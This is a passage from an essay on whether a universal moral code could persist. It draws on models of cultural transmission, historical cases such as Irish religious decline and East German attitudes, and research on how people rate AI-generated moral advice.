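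The four schools remained part of one religion, though, and Sunni jurists came to accept one another's schools as legitimate, much as rabbis accepted the different customs of Spanish and Polish Jews. But courts still had to know which school to apply, and in Cairo a ruler organized this tolerance. In 1265 the sultan Baybars gave each school its own chief judge there.

Tolerance also suits some rules better than others. Two families in one city can follow different marriage laws as long as they don't marry each other, but two expeditions can't both own the same coast, even if each has a reasonable interpretation of what it means to "arrive" there.

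### What survives a schism

Schisms leave much of a moral code intact. Sunni and Shia Muslims both fast in Ramadan, give alms, make the pilgrimage to Mecca, and condemn murder, theft and adultery. Catholics, Copts, Lutherans and Baptists all teach the Ten Commandments. Someone who joined a different church after the splits of 1054 or 1529 would have had to change few of the rules they lived by.

A singleton can contain a great deal of variety, so rival churches with a common core could satisfy the condition of agreement. People needn't agree about communion bread if they agree on rules about weapons and territory. They would also have to enforce those rules against members of their own church when the victims belonged to another.

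Past schisms show that groups can share much of a doctrine and still fight. Catholics and Protestants shared a commandment against killing throughout the Thirty Years' War, in which several million people died. Each side could regard its own killing as lawful war. China and the Soviet Union shared nearly all of Marx and Lenin, but neither writer had explained how to settle a border dispute between socialist countries, and in 1969 the two countries fought over an island in the Ussuri River. The rules that survive a schism tend to be old and general, but a shared code would need specific rules to govern the world.

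The custom of protecting ambassadors is a more hopeful example, because it was specific and survived the Reformation, though under strain. Philip II of Spain banished the English ambassador from his court in 1568 for insulting the pope, and Catholic and Protestant governments quarrelled for decades over whether a foreign envoy could hold his own religious services. They still thought each other heretics, but because they all needed envoys abroad, they eventually let each other's embassies worship as they pleased. Rival churches might likewise keep a rule about territory, where breaches are easy to see. A rule against secret weapons would be harder to keep, because each church would have to rely on the other's members to report their own side.

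## How faithfully norms pass between generations

A church that never splits can still end up with different rules from the ones it began with, if each generation learns them slightly wrong. Transmission fidelity is the probability that a norm passes unchanged from one generation to the next, and 99 per cent sounds high. Suppose each child learns a norm from one adult, and one child in a hundred gets it wrong. After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, the share of lineages that have never changed the norm is

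0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Some of the other lineages would have returned to the original rule by accident. If the rule has only two versions and errors turn each into the other equally often, 57 per cent of people would hold the original after 100 generations. That share would keep falling towards half, where the founders' choice would no longer affect which version people hold.

Lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term, would have to last millions of years. For half the lineages to keep a norm unchanged for even one million years, people could make only about one error in 58,000 lessons. Digital error correction can preserve a text far more accurately, but people also have to learn what the text requires of them.

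### Following the majority

Children see more than one adult, and this can make a great difference. Conformist transmission is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its share of the population alone would predict. Suppose each child looks at three adults picked at random. With probability *D* the child does what most of the three do, and otherwise the child copies just one of them. If a share *x* of adults are deviants, the share among their children, before any errors, is

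*x* − *Dx*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*)

If 5 per cent of adults are deviants, a child who copies one adult has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a deviant, but a child who follows the majority of three has a chance of only 0.7 per cent. With *D* = 0.3, the next generation would have 3.7 per cent deviants. If one child in a hundred also gets the norm wrong (*m* = 0.01), the total is about 4.7 per cent, still lower than before. If only 1 per cent of adults are deviants, errors outweigh conformity and the share rises to 1.7 per cent. The two forces balance near *m*/*D*, which is about 3 per cent. (The exact figure is 3.6.)

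The errors don't accumulate, because when people stray from the norm, their children or grandchildren usually return to it. After a thousand generations, about 96 people in 100 would still hold the norm, even though hardly any lineage would have kept it without a break. *Modeling Cultural Evolution* (McElreath and Henrich, 2006) describes a similar result from a model by Henrich and Robert Boyd, in which conformist learners greatly reduce the average error by combining what they see in several people, even though each of them copies badly.

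Conformity stops protecting the original norm if every error leads to the same rival norm and *m* is larger than roughly *D*/8, or a little under 4 per cent here. The deviants then become the majority instead of settling at a low level, and conformity protects the rival. The strength of conformity, *D*, may also change. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) cites research suggesting that people may learn habits such as conformity during childhood rather than inherit them. If so, *D* is part of the culture, and people could pass it on inaccurately too.

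### Rivals that people prefer

Some norms are more attractive than others. Suppose a rival norm has an advantage *s*, meaning that while it is rare it would grow by a fraction *s* per generation if nobody were a conformist. Conformity shrinks a rare norm by a fraction *D*, so the rival can spread from a handful of people only if

*s* > *D*

With *D* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.4, the rival grows by about 10 per cent per generation. The rival would take 97 generations, or some 2,400 years, to spread from one person in a million to one in a hundred. Its growth would then speed up, because conformity slows a norm less as the norm becomes more common.

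A rival with *s* = 0.2 would die out if it started small, but it would win if it reached a share of (1 − *s*/*D*)/2, which is one-sixth of the population. That is 25 people in a village of 150, perhaps two or three large families, and 1.3 billion people in the whole world.

If one child in a hundred learns the norm wrongly, always in the rival's favour, these errors alone will carry the rival past its threshold once *s* exceeds about 0.14, less than half of *D*. A conformist society can therefore lose its code to a moderately attractive alternative that nobody organized or preached.

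### Errors that lean one way

It therefore matters a great deal whether errors all favour the same rival. Suppose the land rule lets the first expedition claim ten kilometres of coast. Everyone learns the figure by averaging what two adults tell them, and typically mishears each adult by a kilometre. McElreath and Henrich present a model of this kind, in which averaging removes differences between people as fast as new mistakes create them. People's figures never become identical, but the spread settles at about a kilometre.

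The average can still move by chance. In a village of 150, it would typically shift by about 80 metres per generation. In a population of eight billion who all learn from one another, it would shift by about a centimetre, because billions of independent mistakes almost exactly cancel out. After a million years, it would be a little over two metres from where it started.

A large population protects a code against errors only if people are as likely to mishear upwards as downwards, so that the errors cancel out. If each generation mishears by an average of ten metres in favour of larger claims, the permitted stretch will double in a thousand generations, as fast in the world as in the village.

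The anthropologist Dan Sperber built his theory of cultural attraction on biases of this kind. People reconstruct what they hear rather than record it, filling gaps with whatever their minds find natural or their experience leads them to expect. Jansson explains that their versions end up alike because everyone reconstructs them towards the same "attractors". In a game of telephone, where players whisper a message along a line, an odd story typically becomes more ordinary.

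Attraction can preserve a code or destroy it. Suppose people turn a demanding rule into an easy one in 1 per cent of lessons but turn the easy rule into the demanding one in 0.1 per cent. Without conformity, about 91 per cent of people will eventually hold the easy rule, whichever one the founders taught. If the founders taught the easy rule, it will look as though people copied it faithfully.

Farm contracts may show something similar. In *Social Norms* (2007), the economist H. Peyton Young reports that over half of the contracts in Illinois agriculture in the late twentieth century gave landlord and tenant fixed shares of the crop. More than 90 per cent of those used one of three splits (half and half, two-fifths and three-fifths, or one-third and two-thirds), although land and tenants vary much more than that. Young attributes the pattern to people's need for an obvious point to agree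 on. Simple fractions are probably also easier to remember. A code that gave the first comer 17/40 of an island would probably not keep that figure for long.

Some researchers have concluded that attraction overwhelms every other influence on culture. McElreath and Henrich reply that this doesn't follow if there are several attractors. Strong biases then lead people to a few distinct versions of a norm, and even a weak tendency to copy successful people can determine which version spreads. On this account, psychology limits which moral codes could last but doesn't determine which one does.

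The models simplify the people they describe, and researchers in the field know this. *Cultural evolution* (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) discusses a survey of the field's society, in which the "grand challenges" include reaching consensus on the mechanisms that underlie the field's mathematical models.

### One culture after another

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a model of how culture spreads through contact. Each person on a grid has several cultural features, such as language and religion, and each feature has several possible traits. At every step, the computer picks two neighbours at random. The more traits they share, the more likely they are to interact, and if they do, one copies a trait from the other. Neighbours with nothing in common never interact, so the grid can freeze into separate regions that share no traits with the regions next to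 them, even though every interaction makes two people more alike.

Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues found in *Global culture* that these regions are fragile. Their model lets people occasionally change a trait at random. Such a change can give two people on opposite sides of a border something in common, so they start to interact, and one region may eventually absorb the other. If the changes are rare enough, a single culture comes to cover the whole grid.

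But that culture doesn't last. Once in a while a random change spreads to everyone, so over long periods the society passes through a series of monocultures, though at nearly any moment everyone agrees.

If random changes come too often, the society never becomes uniform. Klemm and colleagues estimate that a population of *N* people needs about *N* ln *N* steps to either drop a change or adopt it. In a round of *N* steps, each person gets roughly one chance to copy. A village of 150 can therefore stay uniform if its members together make fewer than about one random change every five rounds. Eight billion people together would have to make fewer than one every 23 rounds. In this model, a very large society is almost always a patchwork that keeps changing.

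A newer version of the model supports the same conclusion. Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, replaced the separate traits with numbers between 0 and 1, which neighbours treat as the same if they are close enough. When people copied imperfectly, everyone's traits drifted towards two particular values, though nobody in the model preferred them. This did not happen on large grids, where cultural regions never fully settled. Even within a single region, people at opposite ends may differ widely although each person is close to the next, much as villagers along a road may all understand their neighbours while those at the two ends speak different languages.

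The conclusion that large societies are unlikely to converge depends on the assumptions that these societies have only two traits and that each person deals with just four neighbours. The copying rule also matters. Andreas Flache and Michael Macy changed Axelrod's model so that several neighbours could influence a person at once. Separate cultures then withstood random changes much better, because a lone deviant could no longer pull a neighbour away from everyone else.

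### Conventions that hardly ever shift

Young's models, which he began publishing in 1993, offer an explanation for that kind of influence. People want to do what others do because they can be worse off if they don't. For example, driving on the left is dangerous if everyone else drives on the right. Each person looks at a sample of what others did recently and picks the best response, but occasionally makes a mistake or tries something new. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) describes how a norm stays in place for a long time, then gives way suddenly once enough people have deviated that the rest do better by joining them.

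Suppose people keep to a convention as long as more than half the population does, and each has a 5 per cent chance of deviating in any period. At least half must deviate in the same period to overturn the convention. This happens about once in 16,000 periods among ten people, once in 90 million among twenty, and once in 10³⁷ among a hundred. A worldwide convention of this kind would be practically permanent.

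That calculation assumes that everyone deals with everyone else. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, studied how long a population takes to move to the convention that is safer for someone who can't predict what others will do. This time can grow exponentially with the number of people in highly connected networks, but it stays short in a population of any size if people deal only with those nearby.

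They illustrate the difference with a grid on which people adopt a new behaviour once two of their four neighbours have. A square block of adopters can't grow by itself. But if one person next to the block adopts by mistake, the people on either side of that person now have two adopting neighbours, and the behaviour spreads until the block has gained a whole new row. Mistakes can also shrink the block, but a large enough block with a better-suited convention will tend to expand. If people are influenced mainly by their neighbours, a convention that one village adopts by chance could therefore spread to everyone.

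Contact between distant people therefore makes an established convention harder to dislodge, and it also helps a convention become universal. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, showed people a picture of a face and paid pairs of them to suggest the same name for it. When each participant met only a few neighbours on a ring, local names emerged and none reached more than 45 per cent of the group. When any two participants could meet, one name displaced all the others within 25 rounds. The groups in the trials Young describes had no more than 96 members, and using the wrong name for a face doesn't cause guilt, as breaking a moral rule can. But the result suggests that a well-connected world could settle on a single convention without anyone in charge.

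Young's theory also helps predict which norms last. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, gives the example of property in marriage. If the husband owns everything, he gets a payoff of 5 and his wife gets 1. If they own it jointly, each gets 3, and if they can't agree, both get nothing. Under the first norm, a woman does better by insisting on joint ownership once more than a quarter of men would accept it. Under joint ownership, a man does better by demanding everything only once more than three-eighths of women would give in. It takes fewer deviations to upset the unequal norm, so the equal one should prevail over the long run.

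Yet husbands controlled their wives' property for centuries in many countries. *A Myopic (and Sometimes Blind) Eye on the Main Chance*, Shalizi's review of Young's 1998 book, suggests part of the explanation. In these models, people divide only what they gain by agreeing. If a landlord and a tenant can't agree, the landlord has an idle field but the tenant may starve. A code can therefore be grossly unfair yet stable if it ruins anyone who refuses it.

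People may also make bad norms last longer than they need to. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports that participants who could choose the penalty for not conforming set it too high, so harmful norms persisted.

### Why the models disagree

Klemm's monocultures replace one another, while Young's conventions can last longer than any civilization, mainly because people in the two models respond differently to a lone deviant. In Klemm's model a person copies one neighbour, and the old trait has no advantage over the new one. Each new trait therefore has a one-in-*N* chance of eventually replacing the old one, but *N* people also produce *N* times as many new traits as one person does, so the population size cancels out. As long as errors are rare enough for the society to stay uniform, the culture changes about once every 1/*m* generations, whether the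 society has a hundred members or a million. In Young's model a lone deviant convinces nobody, because joining him would mean failing to coordinate with everyone else.

A self-enforcing moral code looks more like Young's model, because people benefit from doing what the majority does. Rules that people follow in private, without reward or punishment, may be closer to Klemm's.

Even for an enforced rule, 10³⁷ periods is unrealistic because it assumes that people deviate independently. A famine, a war or a charismatic preacher can change millions of minds at once. If there were a 1 per cent chance per century of an event that turned most people against the code, the code would last about 10,000 years on average, however large the population.

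Norms also depend on one another, so a change in one can upset the rest. Jansson gives the example of vernacular Bibles and new ideas about who could settle doctrine, which later affected literacy, art and the power of states. Jansson also describes how Swedes drove on the left until 1967 in cars with the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. The Swedish government fixed this by moving everyone to the right on a single day. Without a government, people might have kept driving on the left indefinitely, because nobody could safely switch first.

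### Customs that lasted for centuries

Foot binding fits Young's description well. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for many centuries, partly because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to find a husband. The custom then disappeared almost entirely within one generation, though someone studying it in 1850 would have had good reason to call it permanent.

A small custom can also outlive its purpose. According to Young, a change in the law in the early 1960s gave Americans who retired at 62 roughly the same expected benefits as those who retired at 65, so they had little financial reason to wait. Retirements still spiked at 65 well into the 1990s.

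In 2012 the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found evidence that hatred of Jews had persisted in some German towns for nearly six centuries. They compared towns that had Jewish residents when the Black Death arrived in 1348. In many of them, people blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them. About 8 per cent of the towns with such a pogrom had another in the 1920s, compared with about 1 per cent of the other towns. The towns with medieval pogroms also gave the Nazi Party more votes and deported more Jews. Many German towns had expelled their Jews by the sixteenth century, so people seem to have passed on a hostility towards Jews they had never met.

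If that is right, a local attitude can survive for nearly 600 years without a central authority to teach it. But more than nine-tenths of the towns that had killed their Jews during the plague had no pogrom in the 1920s. A difference in risk between towns persisted, but the evidence for it includes only about twenty attacks in the later period. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

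Six centuries is also only about 23 generations. Plain copying at 99 per cent fidelity per generation would leave 79 per cent of lineages unchanged after that time, so even a perfect study of this length couldn't show whether a norm would last for a million years.

Another economist, Morgan Kelly, argued in 2019 that many findings like this one may be statistical accidents, because places near each other tend to be alike. Suppose a hundred towns lie in two regions, and the fifty towns in each region are identical. Any two traits that differ between the regions will then match perfectly across all hundred towns, even if the traits are unrelated. The researcher effectively has only two observations. Kelly examined more than two dozen persistence studies and replaced the historical cause in each with artificial noise that, like real traits, took similar values in neighbouring places. In most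 cases the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did.

The usual tests can't distinguish persistence from geography, though the customs may still have persisted. Voigtländer and Voth partly answer this objection by also comparing towns with others close by. Their study is probably among the better evidence of its kind, but I would not base a claim about permanence on it.

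Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn asked in 2021 why some peoples keep their customs longer than others. They reasoned that copying one's grandparents makes sense if the world hasn't changed since they were young. Using climate records from 500 to 1900, they measured how much the weather had varied from one generation to the next in the places where people's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors had known a more stable climate said tradition mattered more to them. They had also kept more of their customs, including how common it was for women to work outside the home. Children of immigrants to the United States were more likely to marry within their group and speak its language at home if their ancestors came from places with a stable climate.

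Nearby places tend to have similar climates, so Kelly's objection applies here too. Comparing immigrants who live in the same country removes some of the problem, but their ancestral homelands still cluster geographically. If Giuliano and Nunn are right, a code would be hardest to hand down in a time of rapid invention, when parents' advice goes out of date quickly.

### Opinions that gain ground

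American opinion polls can show which moral norms are more likely to be copied. In 2019, Pontus Strimling and three co-authors, including Jansson, published a study of 74 moral issues over 44 years. They started from the finding that liberals are persuaded mainly by arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives are also persuaded by other arguments, such as appeals to loyalty, authority and purity. Arguments about harm or fairness can therefore win over people on both sides, while appeals to purity mostly persuade only conservatives.

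Strimling and colleagues predicted that positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness would gain ground among both liberals and conservatives, and that the best-supported positions would gain fastest. Poll results closely matched both predictions. Acceptance of homosexuality, for example, rose quickly in both groups.

Change of this kind has a direction that people could partly predict from the arguments available on each side, so it isn't random drift. It also happened too fast to be explained entirely by younger generations replacing older ones, so many adults must have changed their minds. A model in which people learn their norms only once, as children, omits these adult changes and makes a code look more stable than it is.

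The study covers one rich country over less than half a century, and other societies may find different arguments persuasive. Still, it suggests that rules against cruelty would last longer than rules about diet or dress. The land rule might not last, because a latecomer can argue that it is unfair for someone to own ten kilometres of coast because their ship was faster, and this would probably appeal to many people who had nothing to gain from it.

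### Uniform codes and permanent codes

A society's agreement on a moral code at one time is weak evidence that the code will last. Societies in Klemm's model are uniform but keep changing, while those in Axelrod's original model can freeze into regions that disagree permanently. Uniformity and stability go together only where people's conduct depends on what the majority does, as under conformity or peer enforcement. In those conditions, having nearly everyone follow a code helps preserve it, because scattered deviants have nobody to join.

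Peer enforcement works against scattered deviants, but it does little against a bias that everyone shares, an event that everyone witnesses, or a rival norm that most people would prefer once they heard the case for it. It can even hide the danger, because people may publicly support a norm they privately reject, which Kuran called preference falsification. A code that 97 per cent of people follow might therefore last another ten thousand years, or it might collapse quickly, as foot binding did.

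## Why dominant beliefs lose their hold

Catholicism once had nearly universal support in Ireland. In the 1971 census, 94 per cent of the population called themselves Catholic, and surveys from the early 1970s found that about nine in ten Catholics went to Mass every week. The Church ran most of the schools, and the law banned divorce and the sale of contraceptives.

Over the next thirty years the Catholic share in the census fell slowly, to 93 per cent in 1981, 92 in 1991 and 88 in 2002. It then dropped to 84 per cent in 2011 and 69 in 2022, although a change in the wording of the question probably explains part of the last drop. Weekly churchgoing dropped much sooner. About 80 per cent of adults went in 1990, under 60 per cent in 1999, and little more than a third by the mid-2010s.

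The moral rules changed as well. In 1983, 67 per cent of Irish voters supported an amendment that added an abortion ban to the constitution, and in 2018, 66 per cent voted to remove it. The Irish still condemn murder and theft, but many gave up the Church's rules about sex and marriage. No foreign army forced this on them, and no rival religion replaced the Church.

### Attendance first, affiliation last

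Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025), in *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, found the same sequence in many other countries. Younger generations first attend services less often, then come to see religion as less important, and only later stop saying they belong to a religion.

The main data came from surveys in 111 countries between 2008 and 2023. In each country, the researchers compared adults under 40 with older adults on whether they attended services weekly, considered religion very important, and had a religion at all. They then ranked the countries from most to least religious. In Senegal, one of the more religious countries, the two age groups differed only in attendance. In Denmark, one of the least religious, they differed mostly in whether they had a religion. Countries in the middle tended to show gaps on all three measures. Data on 58 countries from another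 set of surveys gave much the same result.

The researchers assume that each measure falls slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If the young are always the same step further along this curve than the old, the gap between generations is widest on whichever measure is about halfway down. For example, if 50 per cent of older people and 38 per cent of the young attend weekly, the same step would leave 97 per cent of the young with a religion when 98 per cent of older people have one.

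Stolz and colleagues think people drop the most demanding parts of a religion first, so they stop going to weekly services before they stop calling themselves Buddhists, for example. They also draw on the idea that children are more likely to believe adults who act on what they say. Parents who teach a religion but no longer practise it give their children a reason to doubt that it matters. People who no longer identify with a religion may still keep some of its beliefs. Deseret News (2025) reports that 92 per cent of Brazilians without a religion say they believe in God, compared with 10 per cent of Swedes without one.

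If a code without a ruler declined in the same order, its followers would first stop punishing cheats, because refusing profitable business with a cheat is one of the most demanding things the code requires. They might still sincerely tell pollsters that the code mattered to them. For a generation or more, the code would seem as widely held as before, despite having lost much of its enforcement.

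But most of this evidence compares countries at a single point in time. Comparing Senegal with Denmark shows how countries change only if Senegal is following the same path as Denmark. Stolz and colleagues also followed 17 countries for up to 40 years, and estimated that the whole process takes close to 250 years if it runs at the same speed everywhere. Some countries fitted the pattern badly, and South Africa became more religious on all three measures. Traditionally Muslim countries show only the first two steps so far. In the most religious countries, such as Niger and Mali, the young are about as religious as the old.

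### Security, upbringing and competition

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue that people who grow up safe from hunger, disease and destitution need religion less. They predict that religion will decline as countries become richer and safer, and that danger will bring some people back to it. Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia found that after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, religious faith grew among the people affected while it declined elsewhere in New Zealand. Stolz similarly told the interviewer Kalina Anguelova that people once went on pilgrimages to be healed, and now they have medicine, insurance and the welfare state.

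Wealth hasn't had this effect everywhere. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, point out that it has not brought religious decline to the Middle East, and that people in some countries there have become more religious as they grew richer. Perhaps Saudi Arabia and Qatar haven't been rich for long enough, or perhaps Arabs value Islam partly because it distinguishes them from the West.

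The sociologist David Voas puts more weight on upbringing. He and Alasdair Crockett found in 2005 that two religious parents in Britain had about an even chance of passing their religion on to a child. With one religious parent, the chance was about half that, and the children of parents without a religion nearly always had none either. At those odds, even if religious people married only each other, just one line of descent in 32 would still be religious after five generations. This theory predicts a slow decline that continues even when no adult changes their mind, because less religious generations keep replacing more religious ones.

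Rodney Stark and Roger Finke took nearly the opposite view. They argued that people's demand for religion stays fairly constant, but churches differ in how hard they work to meet it. A church with a monopoly becomes lazy, while competing churches attract more people. If they were right, a universal code would probably lose its hold because it would have no competitors. But church attendance was very high in Ireland and Poland, where Catholicism had a near-monopoly. Voas, Crockett and Daniel Olson also showed in 2002 that much of the apparent link between religious diversity and attendance could result from how researchers had calculated diversity.

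Upbringing alone can't explain the fall in Mass attendance in Ireland in the 1990s. People who came of age between 1990 and 1999 were roughly a fifth of adults by the end of the decade. If none of them had ever gone to Mass and everyone else had carried on as before, attendance would have fallen from 80 per cent to about 64 per cent. It fell further, so many older people must have stopped going. The economy began to boom in the middle of the decade, which fits the security theory. The competition theory fits worst, since no other church gained much.

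Scandal also played a part, though none of the three theories is mainly about it. In 1992 the Irish learned that a popular bishop had secretly fathered a son, and over the following years that bishops had protected priests who abused children. If people believe those who live by what they teach, such news should greatly weaken belief. A shared moral code without clergy would have no bishops to disgrace it, but its followers would presumably still admire some people, whose misconduct could do similar damage.

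### Revivals and plateaus

The world may become more religious for a while, because poorer countries tend to be more religious and have more children. Higher birth rates among religious people can also make a single country more religious, and not only through the growth of insular groups such as the Amish. Stolz and colleagues found that Israel didn't fit their sequence, partly because a growing share of young Israelis have very religious Jewish parents.

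Russia, Georgia, Tajikistan and other formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim traditions don't fit the pattern either, because the young there are about as religious as the old, and sometimes more so. Stolz and colleagues suggest that communist governments had pushed religion below its natural level and that it recovered after 1990 with the help of nationalism. They expect the revival to pass, but they devised this explanation after seeing the data.

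In Russia the revival was also rather shallow. The share of adults who called themselves Orthodox rose from 31 per cent in 1991 to 72 per cent in 2008, but the share who went to services at least monthly rose only from 2 per cent to 7. Still, seventy years of official atheism hadn't made Russians forget which religion was theirs.

Religious decline in the United States seems to have levelled off. The Christian share of adults fell from 78 per cent in 2007 to 71 in 2014 and 62 in 2023–24, according to The Week's *US Christianity's long decline has halted, Pew finds*. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (December 2025) reports that the share of adults with any religion has stayed at about 70 per cent since 2020, and finds no clear evidence of a revival among the young. Among people aged 18 to 24, the share with a religion fell from 74 per cent in 2007 to 63 in 2014 and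 56 in 2023–24.

The share of Americans with a religion can level off even while younger generations are less religious, because generations replace each other slowly. Among the oldest Americans, 83 per cent have a religion, compared with 55 per cent of those born between 1995 and 2002. If about 1.3 per cent of adults are replaced each year, that 28-point gap lowers the total by less than two points in five years. Baptist News Global reports a fall of one point, from 71 per cent in 2020 to 70 in 2025, and survey error could easily hide the difference between that and the expected drop. Before 2020, people of every age were also becoming less religious as they got older. The plateau may therefore mean only that adults have stopped leaving, while the slower decline between generations continues.

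Americans born since 2003 are at least as religious as people a few years older, but Pew Research Center's analysts doubt that this is the start of a new trend. The youngest adults in 2007 also went to services about as often as slightly older adults, but by 2014 they went less often than that older group. Many of the youngest adults still live with their parents and may follow the family's habits until they move out.

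### The end of communist belief

In May 1989 the East German government announced that 98.85 per cent of voters had backed the official candidates in local elections. Ten months later, the former ruling party won 16 per cent of the vote in the first free national election.

Officials had falsified the first result, and many people who did vote for the official list were hiding what they thought. But sincere belief had been declining too. The government put enormous effort into raising young socialists and had an institute in Leipzig to study them. The German Propaganda Archive's *Youth Worldview Action* notes that a book the institute wrote for the public was more optimistic about this effort than its confidential reports to the country's leaders. Hofmann, writing about East Germany's generations, argues that the old ideals no longer worked on young people because they had grown up in a stagnant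 economy, while their parents and grandparents had seen living conditions improve under socialism.

Historians disagree about how communist rule ended in Eastern Europe. In *Uncivil Society*, Stephen Kotkin argues that, outside Poland, the communist establishment brought down its own system with little organized opposition. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this claim spoiled an otherwise interesting book. On either account, the Soviet Union mattered a great deal, because its troops crushed an East German uprising in 1953 but stayed in their barracks in 1989. Kotkin also compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. A code without a ruler wouldn't depend on a foreign army's protection, but anything people support mainly because others do is vulnerable to a similar run.

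Some of what communism taught East Germans outlasted the communist state. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a large German household survey that asked people in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say the state should. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. It was between 21 and 49 points for those born by 1930, depending on the question, and between 3 and 11 points for those born after 1975.

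The gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points in five years. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at that rate it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two-thirds of the change came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

The change then slowed, and by the 2017 survey the gap had hardly narrowed further on four of the five questions. On care for the sick, it had shrunk by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that rate, the remaining 9.8 points would take another 98 years to close. Young people born after reunification also tended to favour the state more if their parents came from the East.

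Some of the gap has other causes. East Germany is poorer, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute about a quarter of the difference to the money its regions receive from the rest of the country. Around three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they may have been those who liked the state least. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that people who stayed for this reason should have kept their views, but individuals moved towards Western views after 1990. Other economists have since found that the two halves of Germany already differed before 1945, for example in how many people voted communist.

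Even so, allegiance to East Germany's ruling party collapsed within months, while attitudes to the welfare state have survived for a generation. People who stop supporting a universal code might also keep many of the attitudes it taught them. But a belief in generous unemployment pay didn't keep East Germany in existence, and the attitudes left behind by a universal code wouldn't be enough to govern the world.

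### Whether the world is converging

If old beliefs were giving way to one new set of values, a universal moral code might become more likely. Jackson and Medvedev tested whether countries' values were converging, using World Values Survey answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers for each country and measured how widely the averages were spread.

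Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread in their answers grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between the first surveys and the latest, the share of people choosing obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

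Countries' values can diverge for a time on the way to agreement. Suppose two countries follow the same S-shaped path towards accepting divorce, but one starts later. When 10 per cent of people in the first accept it, 2 per cent in the second do. Later the figures might be 50 and 16, and finally 99 and 94. The gap grows from 8 points to 34 before it shrinks to 5. *Cultures and Persons* describes research that supports this reading. The research found that values favouring personal freedom rose in almost every country studied, and rose fastest in knowledge economies.

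But Pakistan's views on obedience moved away from Australia's, and averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same on the seven questions where answers diverged most. Wealth didn't produce the same values everywhere either. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, yet the gap between them in acceptance of homosexuality grew by half.

Among 33 countries with data for each decade, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the gap hasn't clearly changed since. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike, so the world may be forming regional moral codes. The statistical link between being close on the map and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave of surveys to 0.35 in the latest, where 0 means no link.

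These results damage a thin code less than a thick one. Countries' answers diverged most on questions about sex, family life and death, and two countries can disagree about divorce while both keep a rule about territory. Governments have converged on some prohibitions. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. In 1977 only 16 countries had abolished the death penalty for all crimes, compared with 113 by the end of 2024. But states passed these laws, and some Mauritanians still live in slavery.

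### What would show that a code was immune

A universal code could lose support because it succeeded. If it prevented war for three centuries, nobody alive would remember why people had wanted it, and under Norris and Inglehart's theory, people may lose interest in whatever once protected them. We could conclude that the code was immune to this only if people who had grown up in complete safety still made sacrifices for it.

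Researchers would need to observe conduct as well as ask about belief, because people give up their affiliation last. They could check whether each new generation still turned away cheats, especially after leaving home, and whether people gave the same answers anonymously as in front of their neighbours. They could also examine how the code fared after a scandal among its most admired followers.

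None of this would show that the code was permanent. To be 95 per cent confident that a code's risk of collapse was below 1 per cent per century, researchers would have to observe about 300 centuries without a collapse, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Thirty separate codes that each lasted a thousand years would be enough, provided nobody had picked them because they lasted. A world with a single code would have only one to observe. Even a 1 per cent risk per century would be far too high for the code to count as locked in.

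## Whether people would accept AI as interpreter of the code

Even a code that lost none of its followers would need some way to settle disputes over its meaning. Churches and courts do this for their members, and an AI system might do it for a code without a ruler. If the two expeditions on the coast and everyone else with a similar case went to the same system, it could apply the same meaning of "arrives" to all of them.

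The system couldn't make the losing crew leave. Either that crew or enough other people would have to accept the ruling and act on it. Under the land rule, a party that takes too much gives back the excess only if enough traders refuse to deal with it. The traders' opinion of the interpreter may therefore matter more than the losing crew's, and the traders have less reason to reject a ruling.

### Liking the advice and taking it

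People think highly of AI's moral advice when they don't know where it comes from. In 2025 Danica Dillion and three co-authors compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Readers rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

GPT-4o's training data may have included some of those columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by using 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4 came out. When people saw both answers without their sources, they found GPT-4's more useful 57 per cent of the time. A panel of academics and clergy chose GPT-4's about as often, but the panel was too small to show a real preference.

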